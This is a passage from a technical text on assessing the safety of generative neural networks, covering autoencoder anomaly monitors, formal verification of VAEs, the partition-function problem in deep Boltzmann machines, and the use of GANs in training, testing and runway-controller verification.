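| 0.01% | 3.6 | 47% |

The first row is a realistic choice in research. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) sets the threshold so that 5% of the normal training inputs exceed it. The last row is optimistic, because a threshold high enough to cause so few false alarms would also miss more anomalies. Such a threshold is also difficult to set, because only about ten out of 100,000 normal frames would exceed it. Those 100,000 frames amount to less than three hours of recording, which can hardly include every kind of weather.

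Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms less than it would if frames were independent. With independent frames, a 1% false alarm rate per frame would fall to one in a million, or about one false alarm every 28 hours. Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so low sun that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next twenty. The developer therefore has to measure the rate on continuous recordings.

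Research papers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% detection has an AUROC of at least 0.89, which sounds good but doesn't show that the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour. The reconstruction error doesn't show how likely an input is to be abnormal either, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against reading it as a calibrated probability.

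### Properties of a monitor

If τ is the threshold, an assessor can ask for proofs of two properties:

$$x \in X \Rightarrow E(x) \le \tau \qquad\qquad x \in B \Rightarrow E(x) > \tau$$

The left one rules out false alarms on a set X of normal inputs, and the right one rules out missed detections on a set B of known bad inputs. In the machine example, the error is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. If B contains all temperatures from 20 to 50 with vibrations from 0 to 10, the lowest error is 25, at (20, 10), so a threshold of 1 detects every input in B. If B also includes vibrations up to 50, (30, 30) is a counterexample because its error is 0.

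On real networks, these properties are harder to prove than a classifier's robustness. A classifier with ten classes needs only nine comparisons between scores, while an autoencoder for small colour images has 3,072 outputs, each of which must be compared with an input that also varies. A verifier that bounds outputs and inputs separately could not rule out differences of up to 1, even if the network copied values between 0 and 1 perfectly. Loose bounds are most harmful when proving detection, because any output that might equal its input adds nothing to the guaranteed minimum error.

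Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, analysed a five-layer autoencoder that cleans up a sensor signal before a controller uses it. They added a spike to a signal of 100 time points and computed bounds on the reconstruction. All 100 points stayed within the limits when the permitted deviation from the clean signal was 0.0389, but only 95 did when it was 0.0233, which the paper reports as 95% robustness. An assessor should treat the stricter property as unproved, since the controller receives all 100 points.

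In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verified part of a system that sends images by radio. An encoder turns an image into radio symbols, the radio channel adds noise, and a decoder reconstructs the image. They wanted to bound the decoder's worst-case error. Squared error is awkward for bound propagation, so they used mean absolute error, which ReLUs can express exactly because |r| = ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r).

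Existing verifiers could not handle the decoder's transposed convolutions, which enlarge a small code into an image. Le and colleagues replaced them with upsampling followed by ordinary convolutions and retrained the network, with little loss of image quality. The proofs therefore apply only to the modified decoder.

The largest model has 143,400 parameters. After ordinary training, its guaranteed error was above 1, which is uninformative because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Retraining the decoder to reduce its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can increase the distance between two inputs, lowered the constant from 215.6 to 25.5 and the guaranteed error to 0.08. Even this is a weak guarantee for safety, because an average error of 0.08 would allow 82 of the 1,024 pixels to be completely wrong, enough to erase a pedestrian from a nine-by-nine patch.

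### What sampling does to a guarantee

A normally distributed latent variable can take any value, however unlikely. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) points out that extreme values can make the decoder output garbage, so a property that has to hold for every random draw would almost always be false. The paper instead requires that, for every input in the set, the probability of a violation is at most ε.

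To prove this, Dvijotham and colleagues restrict the latent variables to a box, bound the network's output for values inside it, and add the probability that a draw falls outside it. A larger box leaves out less probability but makes the bounds looser. With ten latent variables, a box of three standard deviations in each direction leaves out 2.7% of all draws, and a box of four leaves out 0.06%. They tested the method with ε = 0.01 on small networks that predict curves, not on VAEs. At 10 frames a second, a 1% chance of violation per frame would permit 360 violations an hour.

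The number of random values also affects how much of the noise a proof covers. Le and colleagues give the example of limiting noise to three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of the noise on each transmitted value. Their largest model transmits 512 values, and the chance that all of them stay within these limits is about 25%. They state that the 99.7% does not apply to all the values together, but a reader could easily mistake it for the coverage of the whole proof.

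Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, developed tighter bounds for random networks. They applied them to an image classifier that randomly switches off neurons and should have low confidence on unfamiliar images. The guaranteed AUROC under small image changes rose from 0 with earlier methods to 0.29, which is still below the 0.5 of random guessing.

Developers can often avoid the problem by using the mean μ as the code in operation instead of sampling it, which turns the VAE into an ordinary feedforward network. A proof for that network does not apply to a product that still samples.

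### Certified variational autoencoders

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, build the guarantee into the network before training. Their property requires that a change δ to the input moves the reconstruction by at most r, with a probability above ε:

$$P\big(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le r\big) > \varepsilon$$

(Here ε is the probability of success, not of a violation.) Suppose the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most a, the encoder's mean has one of at most b, and the standard deviations σ are fixed. The property then holds for every input and every change smaller than

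$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

Barrett and colleagues tested networks with three layers and ten latent variables on images of handwritten digits and clothing. With settings from their experiments (r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1), the formula permits a change of 0.22 if both constants are 5, and 0.05 if both are 10. Changing a single pixel by 22% of the brightness range reaches the 0.22 limit. The guarantee allows the reconstruction to move by 8, although a typical digit is only about 9 away from a black image. It also covers little more than half of the random draws.

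In every test, the smallest harmful change an attack found was larger than the formula's guaranteed value. Lower constants made the networks more robust but worsened the reconstructions. With constants below about 5, the reconstructions were too poor, and above about 10, the networks were no more robust than standard VAEs.

These guarantees concern stable reconstructions, but a monitor needs the autoencoder to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. A Lipschitz constant can guarantee that too, but only if it is below 1. For example, if the constant is 0.5 for the whole autoencoder and a new input is 10 away from a normal one that the network reproduces perfectly, the two outputs are at most 5 apart. The new input's reconstruction is therefore at least 5 away from the new input. But the same limit applies to two normal inputs that are 10 apart, so the network can't reproduce both.

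*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) avoids this conflict with an encoder whose units respond to learned ranges of the input. The code collapses when an input lies outside the ranges of all units. Because the decoder has a limited Lipschitz constant, such inputs have a proven minimum error. Adding this guarantee lowered the average AUROC on six datasets from 0.908 to 0.851. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that fall outside only some of the ranges, which is the usual case for real anomalies according to the paper.

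### What to require of an autoencoder monitor

The assessor should ask for the number of false alarms per hour on continuous recordings that the developer did not use for training or for setting the threshold. Training lowers the error most on the training data, so new normal data usually have higher errors and cause alarms more often than the chosen percentage.

Detection rates should be reported separately for each type of anomaly, because a high average can hide a type that the autoencoder always misses. The tests should include normal patterns at abnormal strength, such as (50, 50), and mixtures of two normal conditions. Simple limits on each sensor reading would catch the patterns at abnormal strength without a network, and an engineer can check those limits by reading the code.

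The developer should also search for anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well. For a code of two numbers, a grid search is enough. For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest an optimisation that follows the gradient of the error. Since these failures can appear and disappear during training, the developer has to repeat the search for every new version. If engineers can define a fault exactly, such as a sensor stuck at one value, the assessor should also ask whether a verifier can prove that the autoencoder detects it.

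Finally, the developer should run the monitor and the network it protects on the same test data and count the cases where the network is wrong but the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that detects 90% of anomalies adds little safety if the network handles those correctly and fails on the other 10%.

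## Deep Boltzmann machines

A deep Boltzmann machine assigns a probability to every possible input pattern, whereas a feedforward network turns an input into an output. Engineers can use such a model to flag improbable sensor readings, fill in missing ones or generate artificial data.

The machine consists of units that are either on (1) or off (0). Visible units v hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and hidden units h represent regularities in the data. A state specifies whether each unit is on or off. An energy function assigns each state a number, called its energy. States with lower energy are more likely, which is why researchers call the machine an energy-based model.

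The restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, has one hidden layer and no connections within a layer. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009), in *Deep Boltzmann Machines*, leave out the biases for clarity and define it by

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} v_i W_{ij} h_j, \qquad p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_h e^{-E(v,h)}, \qquad Z = \sum_v \sum_h e^{-E(v,h)}$$

The number Z is the partition function. It adds up e<sup>−E</sup> over all states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

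### A machine with five units

A small example has three visible units and two hidden units. Hidden unit h₁ connects to v₁ and v₂, and h₂ connects to v₂ and v₃, each with a weight of ln 2 (about 0.69). The other weights are zero. Then e<sup>−E</sup> starts at 1 and doubles for each connection whose two units are both on.

| Visible units on | Both hidden off | Only h₁ on | Only h₂ on | Both hidden on | Sum | Probability |
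|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.5% |
| v₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6.7% |
| v₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 10.1% |
| v₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6.7% |
| v₁, v₂ | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 16.9% |
| v₁, v₃ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 10.1% |
| v₂, v₃ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 16.9% |
| all | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 28.1% |

The 32 entries add up to Z = 89, so the last pattern has a probability of 25/89.

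Summing over the visible units first reduces the calculation of Z from 32 terms to four, one for each setting of the two hidden units. When the hidden units are fixed, the visible units are independent of each other, so the sum over them becomes a product with one factor per visible unit. With both hidden units on, the product is (1 + 2)(1 + 4)(1 + 2) = 45, the total of that column.

A deep Boltzmann machine has at least two hidden layers. With two, the energy is

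$$E(v,h^1,h^2) = -\sum_{i,j} v_i W^1_{ij} h^1_j - \sum_{j,m} h^1_j W^2_{jm} h^2_m$$

and p(v) is again the sum of e<sup>−E</sup> over all hidden states, divided by Z. Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained one on images of handwritten digits, with 784 visible units, 500 units in the first hidden layer and 1,000 in the second. The shortcut still works, because fixing the 500 units makes the units in the other two layers independent. That leaves 2<sup>500</sup> terms, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>. A computer that added 10<sup>18</sup> terms per second would need about 10<sup>125</sup> years. Their largest model, for photographs of toys, had hidden layers of 4,000 units and about 68 million parameters.

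### Mean-field inference and sampling

Some systems use the hidden units as features for classification, which requires the probability that each unit is on for a given input. In an RBM, this probability can be calculated exactly as σ(Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>i</sub>) for hidden unit j, where σ is the sigmoid. With v₁ and v₂ on in the example, the probabilities are 4/5 for h₁ and 2/3 for h₂. In a deep machine, each hidden layer depends on the other, so developers have to approximate these probabilities.

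Mean-field inference replaces each hidden unit by a number μ between 0 and 1 and repeats these updates until the numbers settle:

$$\mu^1_j \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\sum_i W^1_{ij} v_i + \sum_m W^2_{jm}\mu^2_m\Big), \qquad \mu^2_m \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\sum_j W^2_{jm}\mu^1_j\Big)$$

The mean-field values μ can settle far from the true probabilities. Suppose each hidden layer has one unit, the weight between the two units is 8, and the input and biases contribute −4 to each. "Both on" and "both off" then have the same energy and are much more likely than the states with only one unit on, so each unit is on with probability ½. The updates bring both values of μ to about 0.98 if the second unit's μ starts above 0.5, and to about 0.02 if it starts below. An assessor therefore needs to know the starting values as well as the weights.

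Salakhutdinov and Hinton chose this approximation because they expected an image or a sound to have one dominant interpretation, in which case the method should be adequate. They also suggest that a model that favours one interpretation may be better for a system that has to act on the result, even if the model fits the data slightly less well.

Gibbs sampling keeps each unit either on or off and repeatedly redraws it at random, given the current state of its neighbours. The fraction of time a unit is on approaches the true probability, but as *MRF sampling* (2010) notes, this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. In the two-unit example, the sampler switches between "both off" and "both on" about once in 56 rounds. With a weight of 20 and contributions of −10, it switches about once in 22,000 rounds, so a run of 1,000 rounds would usually give a probability near 0 or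 1 instead of ½, with no sign of the error in the run itself.

### What a verifier can and cannot bound

Verification methods for feedforward networks need a function that a computer can evaluate. If a property limits p(v), the probability that a deep Boltzmann machine assigns to an input v, checking even one input requires the partition function Z, which is usually intractable to compute exactly. An assessor can confirm a counterexample for a ReLU network by running the network once, but might be unable to confirm a suspected counterexample for a deep Boltzmann machine.

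Many uses don't need the probability itself, though. Z is the same for every input, so it cancels when two inputs are compared. In the five-unit machine, the pattern with all visible units on is 25/4 times as likely as the one with none on, whatever Z is. For an RBM, the logarithm of the numerator is

$$\ln \sum_h e^{-E(v,h)} = \sum_j \ln\Big(1 + e^{\sum_i W_{ij} v_i}\Big)$$

The score is the output of a feedforward network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. A monitor that raises an alarm when the score is too low does not use the partition function Z, and a verifier could bound the score by relaxing the activation function.

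In a deep Boltzmann machine, the numerator of the probability is also a sum over too many states to compute exactly. A developer can replace it with a score that uses a fixed number of mean-field updates, which a verifier could unroll like a recurrent network. The score also multiplies pairs of computed values, so verifying it involves difficulties similar to those of an LSTM. A proof about this approximate score does not establish how far the score is from the true probability.

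### The hardness of evaluating an RBM

Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* that even a very rough estimate of p(v) is hard to obtain in the worst case. Let n be the number of visible units and K any fixed number. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n can always estimate p(v) to within a factor of e<sup>Kn</sup>. This holds even when there are no more hidden units than visible ones.

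Their proof uses the fact that large weights let a single state dominate Z. They use units with values −1 and 1 and no biases. If M is the largest value that −E takes in any state, then

$$e^M \le Z \le 4^n e^M$$

because a machine with n visible and n hidden units has 4<sup>n</sup> states. When the weights grow faster than n, the factor 4<sup>n</sup> becomes unimportant, and a rough estimate of Z gives a good estimate of M. Alon and Naor had already shown that estimating M closely is NP-hard. Since the numerator of p(v) is easy to compute, estimating p(v) is as hard as estimating Z.

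Sampling from an RBM is also hard. Long and Servedio show that, unless RP = NP, no fast algorithm can produce samples for every RBM whose distribution is within 1/12 of the RBM's own, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a limited, one-sided chance of error. Both results also apply to deep Boltzmann machines, since a deep machine becomes an RBM when all weights to its second hidden layer are zero.

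Like the hardness theorem for ReLU networks, these results concern the worst case, so they do not show that a particular machine is hard to evaluate. Long and Servedio suggest that trained RBMs may work well in practice because their weights are smaller than those in the proof.

*Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion* (Niimi, 2026) describes the partition function, Z, as a drawback that comes with the flexibility of energy-based models, which can turn any non-negative function into a probability distribution. This partly supports the claim that flexible models are harder to verify, but flexibility alone does not determine whether Z is needed. An RBM can represent the same distributions whether the system uses p(v) or only the score, and only p(v) requires Z.

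### Estimates without a guaranteed error

The usual way to estimate Z is annealed importance sampling. It starts by multiplying all weights by β = 0, so every state has the same probability and Z is the number of states, which is 32 for the five-unit machine. The program then raises β to 1 in many small steps. At each step, it calculates the factor by which the current state's unnormalised probability changes, then uses Gibbs sampling to move to a new state. The product of these factors, averaged over many runs, estimates the factor by which Z has grown.

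Salakhutdinov and Hinton used 20,000 values of β and 100 runs for the digit machine. They estimated ln Z at 356.18, with a one-standard-error range of 356.06 to 356.29, or about 12% of Z in either direction. This narrow range comes from the spread between runs, so it cannot account for likely states that no run reached.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a machine has 20 units, one state contributes 10<sup>9</sup> to Z, and each of the other million or so states contributes 1. A program that draws 1,000 states at random has a 99.9% chance of missing the dominant state. It would then estimate Z at about a million, roughly 950 times too low, and the calculated error would be zero because every sample contributed exactly 1. Raising β gradually makes such misses less likely but does not rule them out.

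If the estimate of Z is too low, every probability comes out too high. *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* (2014) warns that the method can overestimate log-likelihood by tens of nats. An error of 20 nats inflates a probability by a factor of almost 500 million. The paper introduces a second estimator, RAISE, designed to err on the low side. The two estimators agreed closely on full-size RBMs and deep Boltzmann machines, and RAISE also matched the exact values on RBMs small enough for those values to be calculated. Agreement between the estimators is better evidence than either estimate alone, but RAISE's lower bound is random, so a single run can exceed the true value.

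Developers may also report a "variational lower bound" on the log-probability of test data. For the digit machine, this bound averaged −83.35 on 100 test images, against an estimated true log-probability of −82.86. The bound is guaranteed only if Z is exact, and an estimated Z can put it above the true value, so an assessor should not accept it as proof.

Researchers are still working on the method. *Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) used 3,900 runs of 7,200 steps each and checked how unevenly the runs contributed to the result. *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* (2026) found advantages in using a different starting distribution. Neither approach provides a hard limit on the error.

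### Where the family is still in use

New applications of deep Boltzmann machines are rare. Niimi calls them underexplored as an applied tool, and that paper fuses consumer or census records, not sensor readings. The models would suit sensor fusion because they can infer a missing input from the others. *Solving Classical and Quantum Spin Glasses with Deep Boltzmann Quantum States* (2026) applies them to physics and describes Boltzmann machines as notoriously hard to train.

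*Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) tests a deep Boltzmann machine with hidden layers of 48 and 24 units, and is the closest recent example to a safety monitor. The anomaly score is the energy after ten mean-field updates. On network traffic with simulated attacks, the machine had an AUROC of 0.995, against 0.993 for an autoencoder. On bank customers, where the "anomalies" were people who accepted an offer, the machine had 0.713 and the autoencoder 0.731, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaging the two models' rankings gave 0.745.

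This machine is small enough for an assessor to check the approximation. Computing the exact numerator for one input requires a sum over all states of the 24 units in the second hidden layer. The sum has about 17 million terms, which an ordinary computer can handle. The traffic data have 144 bits per connection, so only 10,440 inputs differ from a given one in one or two bits. A program can test them all to determine whether a local property holds. Many of these inputs could never occur, because several bits together encode one measurement, so the assessor would do better to change whole measurements.

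Older fault-diagnosis systems are a more likely place to find deep Boltzmann machines. *A review on deep learning in planetary gearbox health state recognition* lists the architecture among six mainstream algorithms. Documentation may also mention deep belief networks, which also consist of stacked RBMs but have only downward connections in their lower layers. *Research Progress on Data-Driven Industrial Fault Diagnosis Methods* lists deep belief networks among the common methods, and *A Review of Machine Learning for Cavitation Intensity Recognition* (2025) reports their use on hydraulic systems, gears and gas turbines. *A review of deep learning in blink detection* describes a deep belief network that detects blinking to judge whether a driver is tired.

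### Finding out which network the product runs

In many of these systems, the Boltzmann machine is used only during development. In *Fault Diagnosis for Rotating Machinery Using Vibration Measurement Deep Statistical Feature Learning* (2016), Li, Sánchez and colleagues trained a deep Boltzmann machine on vibration data, added a classification layer and adjusted all the weights with labelled examples, as in an ordinary feedforward network. The classifier correctly identified 95.17% of gearbox conditions and 91.75% of bearing conditions. If the product contains only such a classifier, the assessor can verify it as a feedforward network with sigmoids, because the classifier has no partition function and needs no sampling.

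The developer has to supply the weights as they are after this last stage of training. The inputs to Li and colleagues' network are statistics of the vibration signal, such as its variance, so a proof for small changes in those statistics does not directly cover small changes in the signal.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton combined a deep Boltzmann machine with a feedforward network in their classifiers. They ran mean-field inference on each image, then gave the image and the resulting values for the second hidden layer to the feedforward network. For the digits, that network has 784 pixel inputs and 1,000 inputs from the hidden layer. It misclassified 0.95% of test images, compared with 1.6% for a network that started from random weights.

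An exported file may contain only the feedforward part, whose 1,784 inputs are 784 pixels and 1,000 values that mean-field updates compute from those pixels. If the developer varies the pixels and keeps the 1,000 values fixed, the proof covers combinations that the product will generally never produce. Letting each of these values vary freely between 0 and 1 is sound but may make the property impossible to prove. It is better to include the mean-field updates in the verified network, with the same starting values and number of updates as in the product.

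The assessor can look for such updates, and for any random draws, in the exported graph and the surrounding software. Running the same input twice is a useful first test, since different outputs would suggest sampling. Identical outputs do not rule out sampling, because the software may reset its random number generator before each run. If the product samples, its outputs need statistical evidence.

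## Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces artificial data, usually images, that resemble a set of real examples. It provides no formula for the probability of an input, whereas a deep Boltzmann machine defines one that is intractable to compute. However, a GAN generates an image in a single pass, without Gibbs sampling.

The finished product seldom contains a GAN. An assessor is more likely to find one in the safety argument, because developers use GANs to generate training data, create test scenes, and model a camera as a function that a verifier can analyse.

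### Training two networks against each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, its latent variables, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the image is real. The training objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

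where x is a real image. The training procedure alternates between the two networks. It adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this expression, then the generator's weights to lower it. The generator never receives a real image. It learns only from how the discriminator's output would change if the generated pixels changed.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

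where the two p's describe how often x occurs among real and generated images. Suppose 20% of real runway images show skid marks but only 5% of the generated ones do. For images with skid marks, this discriminator outputs 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, and the generator can improve by producing more of them. When the two distributions match, the output is ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum, but the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity.

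Reusing the discriminator as a runtime monitor for unfamiliar images is unsafe. After ideal training, it outputs ½ for every real image, and the training objective does not constrain its output for images in neither the real nor the generated set, such as those from a broken camera.

### Samples without probabilities

A GAN cannot give a useful probability for an image, as a small example shows. Suppose a generator has one latent variable z between 0 and 1 and produces two pixels, z and z². All its images lie on a curve, so it can produce (0.5, 0.25) but not (0.5, 0.26), although nobody could see the difference. Similarly, the images from a generator with four latent variables and 1,024 pixels form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space. Almost every real photograph lies off that surface, so the model would give it a probability of zero.

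Developers cannot use a GAN's likelihood as an alarm signal, as they might with a variational autoencoder. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated likelihoods by generating many images and placing a small normal distribution around each one. They concede that this estimate varies a lot and works poorly for data with many dimensions.

### Mode collapse and the birthday test

A generator can produce convincing images and still leave out whole kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse. The training objective penalizes this only weakly. Suppose 5% of real images show a wet runway, and the generator produces none of these but matches the rest perfectly. For every image it does produce, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.487 instead of 0.5. A discriminator trained on a limited number of images could easily miss this difference.

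Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Similarly, duplicates in a small sample of generated images suggest that the generator can produce few distinct images. The tester generates a sample, uses a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checks them by eye for duplicates. If samples of size s often contain a duplicate, the number of distinct images is roughly s².

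| Generator and subject | Sample size with about even odds of a duplicate | Estimated distinct images | Real images in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 | over 200,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | over 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 500 | 250,000 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 50 | 2,500 | 6,000 |

DCGAN is a widely used convolutional design, and ALI adds a network that maps images back to latent variables. Duplicates among the generated images did not match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data. In a rough experiment with DCGANs, the number of distinct faces generated grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off.

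The square is only a rule of thumb. If N images are equally likely, a sample of s contains a duplicate with probability of about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

A 50% chance of a duplicate at s = 400 then gives N ≈ 115,000. Arora and Zhang also found duplicates in 90% of samples of 640 faces, which gives N ≈ 89,000, so the two estimates agree reasonably well.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday theorem assumes all images are equally likely. If a single image made up 10% of the output, a sample of 20 would have a 61% chance of containing it at least twice, even if the other 90% were highly varied. Arora and Zhang accept this but argue that such concentration would itself be a failure of training.

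A more serious limitation for safety is that the test cannot show which images are missing. A generator could produce a billion different images of dry runways and pass the test. The developer should therefore also list the conditions in the operating domain and count how often each appears among the generated images.

The test also needs a person to judge the pairs. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaces that person with a face-recognition network and estimates that a GAN trained on 20,000 faces can produce about 60,000 distinct ones. For runways or roads, a developer would need a comparable network, and its mistakes would distort the count.

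### Generated images for training and testing

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, mention GANs that enlarge medical image collections and others that reveal errors in driving networks. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.)

A GAN that supplies training data can pass its weaknesses on to the network trained on that data. A GAN trained on 500 scans has no information about tumour types absent from those scans, and mode collapse can make rare types even rarer in its output. Generated images may also be faulty. Arora and Zhang found the same noise pattern in 43 of 900 generated bedroom images. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 generated images would contain about 480 faulty ones.

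The assessor can judge how GAN-generated images affect the classifier without analysing the GAN. The developer trains the classifier once with the generated images and once without, then compares both versions on real images that neither the GAN nor the classifier has used. The developer should report results separately for each rare condition, since an improvement on common cases can hide a loss on the rare ones.

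To test a steering network, engineers might use a GAN to turn a picture of a sunny road into a rainy one, then check that the steering command stays nearly the same. A failure is a useful lead because an engineer can inspect the picture, and may find that the GAN moved a lane marking and the network was right to steer differently. A pass is harder to interpret because nobody looks at thousands of passed images, and every test may pass if the generated rain is too light. Passes are therefore weak evidence until someone has compared the generated scenes with real ones.

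### A generator in place of a camera

Nobody can list all the images a camera might take of a runway, so Katz and colleagues trained a GAN to approximate them. A verifier could then analyse an image-based controller together with the aircraft's motion.

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A small network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

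$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

The network's input is a greyscale image of only 8 × 16 pixels. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists this among the simplifications that made the analysis feasible. The original colour images have 200 × 360 pixels, so the reduction takes each image from 216,000 values to 128.

Katz and colleagues trained the GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator receives the true p and θ along with two latent variables, which represent differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Verification tools mostly required fully connected ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN and then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate its generator. When they instead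 trained the simpler network directly against the discriminator, it suffered mode collapse and seemed to produce only views between the dashes.

The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can form a single network:

$$(p, \theta, z_1, z_2) \;\to\; \text{128 pixels} \;\to\; (\hat p, \hat\theta) \;\to\; \phi$$

This network has four inputs instead of 128, and two of them are physical quantities. The verification then has four steps:

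1. Divide the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values, using branch and bound on the inputs.
3. From those angles and the equations of motion, find every cell that the aircraft could occupy at the next moment.
4. Mark the cells beyond the edges of the runway, 10 metres from the centre line, as unsafe. Then mark every cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

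The aircraft stays on the runway if it starts in any unmarked cell. The unmarked cells cover every position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. In most of the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. The analysis is inconclusive for these cells.

Katz and colleagues also followed the reachable cells forwards from all positions on the runway with heading errors below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds the cells had shrunk to a small region around the centre line and no longer changed. That region is an inductive invariant, so the proof also holds at all later times. The latent variables may take new values at every step, so the proof covers every sequence of views the generator can produce.

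### From generated images to real ones

The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, and a camera image will almost never match one exactly. Extending the proof to the real aircraft therefore requires showing that camera images are close to generated ones and that small differences do not matter.

Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image nearest to each training image. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. The generator's recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of a generated image. In the worst match for the generator they used, the line at the edge of the runway was at a slightly wrong angle. A generator usually fits its training images best, so an assessor should ask for the same calculation on new images.

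The second part needs a bound on how much the controller's output can change as the image changes. Suppose a verifier proves that the steering angle changes by at most 2 degrees per unit of image distance, and every camera image lies within 0.5 of a generated image for the same state. The real steering angle is then at most 1 degree outside the range computed for its cell. The developer can widen every range by 1 degree and repeat steps 3 and 4. If the aircraft still stays on the runway, the proof extends to all images within 0.5 of a generated image for the same state. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated variation and pixel noise to future work.

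No calculation of this kind can prove that every camera image lies within 0.5 of a generated one. The training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues list other weather and times of day as future work. There is no reason to expect the generator to produce snow, a parked vehicle or dirt on the lens.

The range of the latent variables also matters. Both varied between −1 and 1 during training, but Katz and colleagues verified only values between −0.8 and 0.8 because they found that values near the limits often produced images with visible faults. The narrower range keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the random draws. They report that recall hardly suffered, which supports the decision, but an assessor should always check whether a developer narrowed the range because the images were unrealistic or because the proof failed.

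Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a runtime monitor that avoids these questions because it needs no model of the images. They also use the perception network's measured error rates to calculate how likely the estimates are to violate the monitor's assumption.

### Generators in the verification competition

Three benchmarks in the 2025 competition connect a generator to another network. The table gives the results Kaulen and colleagues report under exact scoring.

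| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Tools that solved every problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN (vehicle images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 of 6 |
| LinearizeNN (taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 6 of 7 |
| Distribution shift (digits) | 342,000 to 855,000 | 792 | 65 | 7 | 3 of 5 |

In the cGAN benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four latent variables, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The discriminator estimates the distance from the image. The property requires this estimate to stay close to the input distance while all five inputs vary within small ranges. PyRAT, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems, although some of the networks are vision transformers. The small number of inputs probably helps, as it does for the lattice networks.

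A proof on this benchmark shows that the generator and discriminator agree about a distance. Because developers train them together, both could make the same mistake and treat a vehicle drawn at 15 metres as 20 metres away. A counterexample does not show which network is wrong. Checking either result would require measuring the distance in the picture independently.

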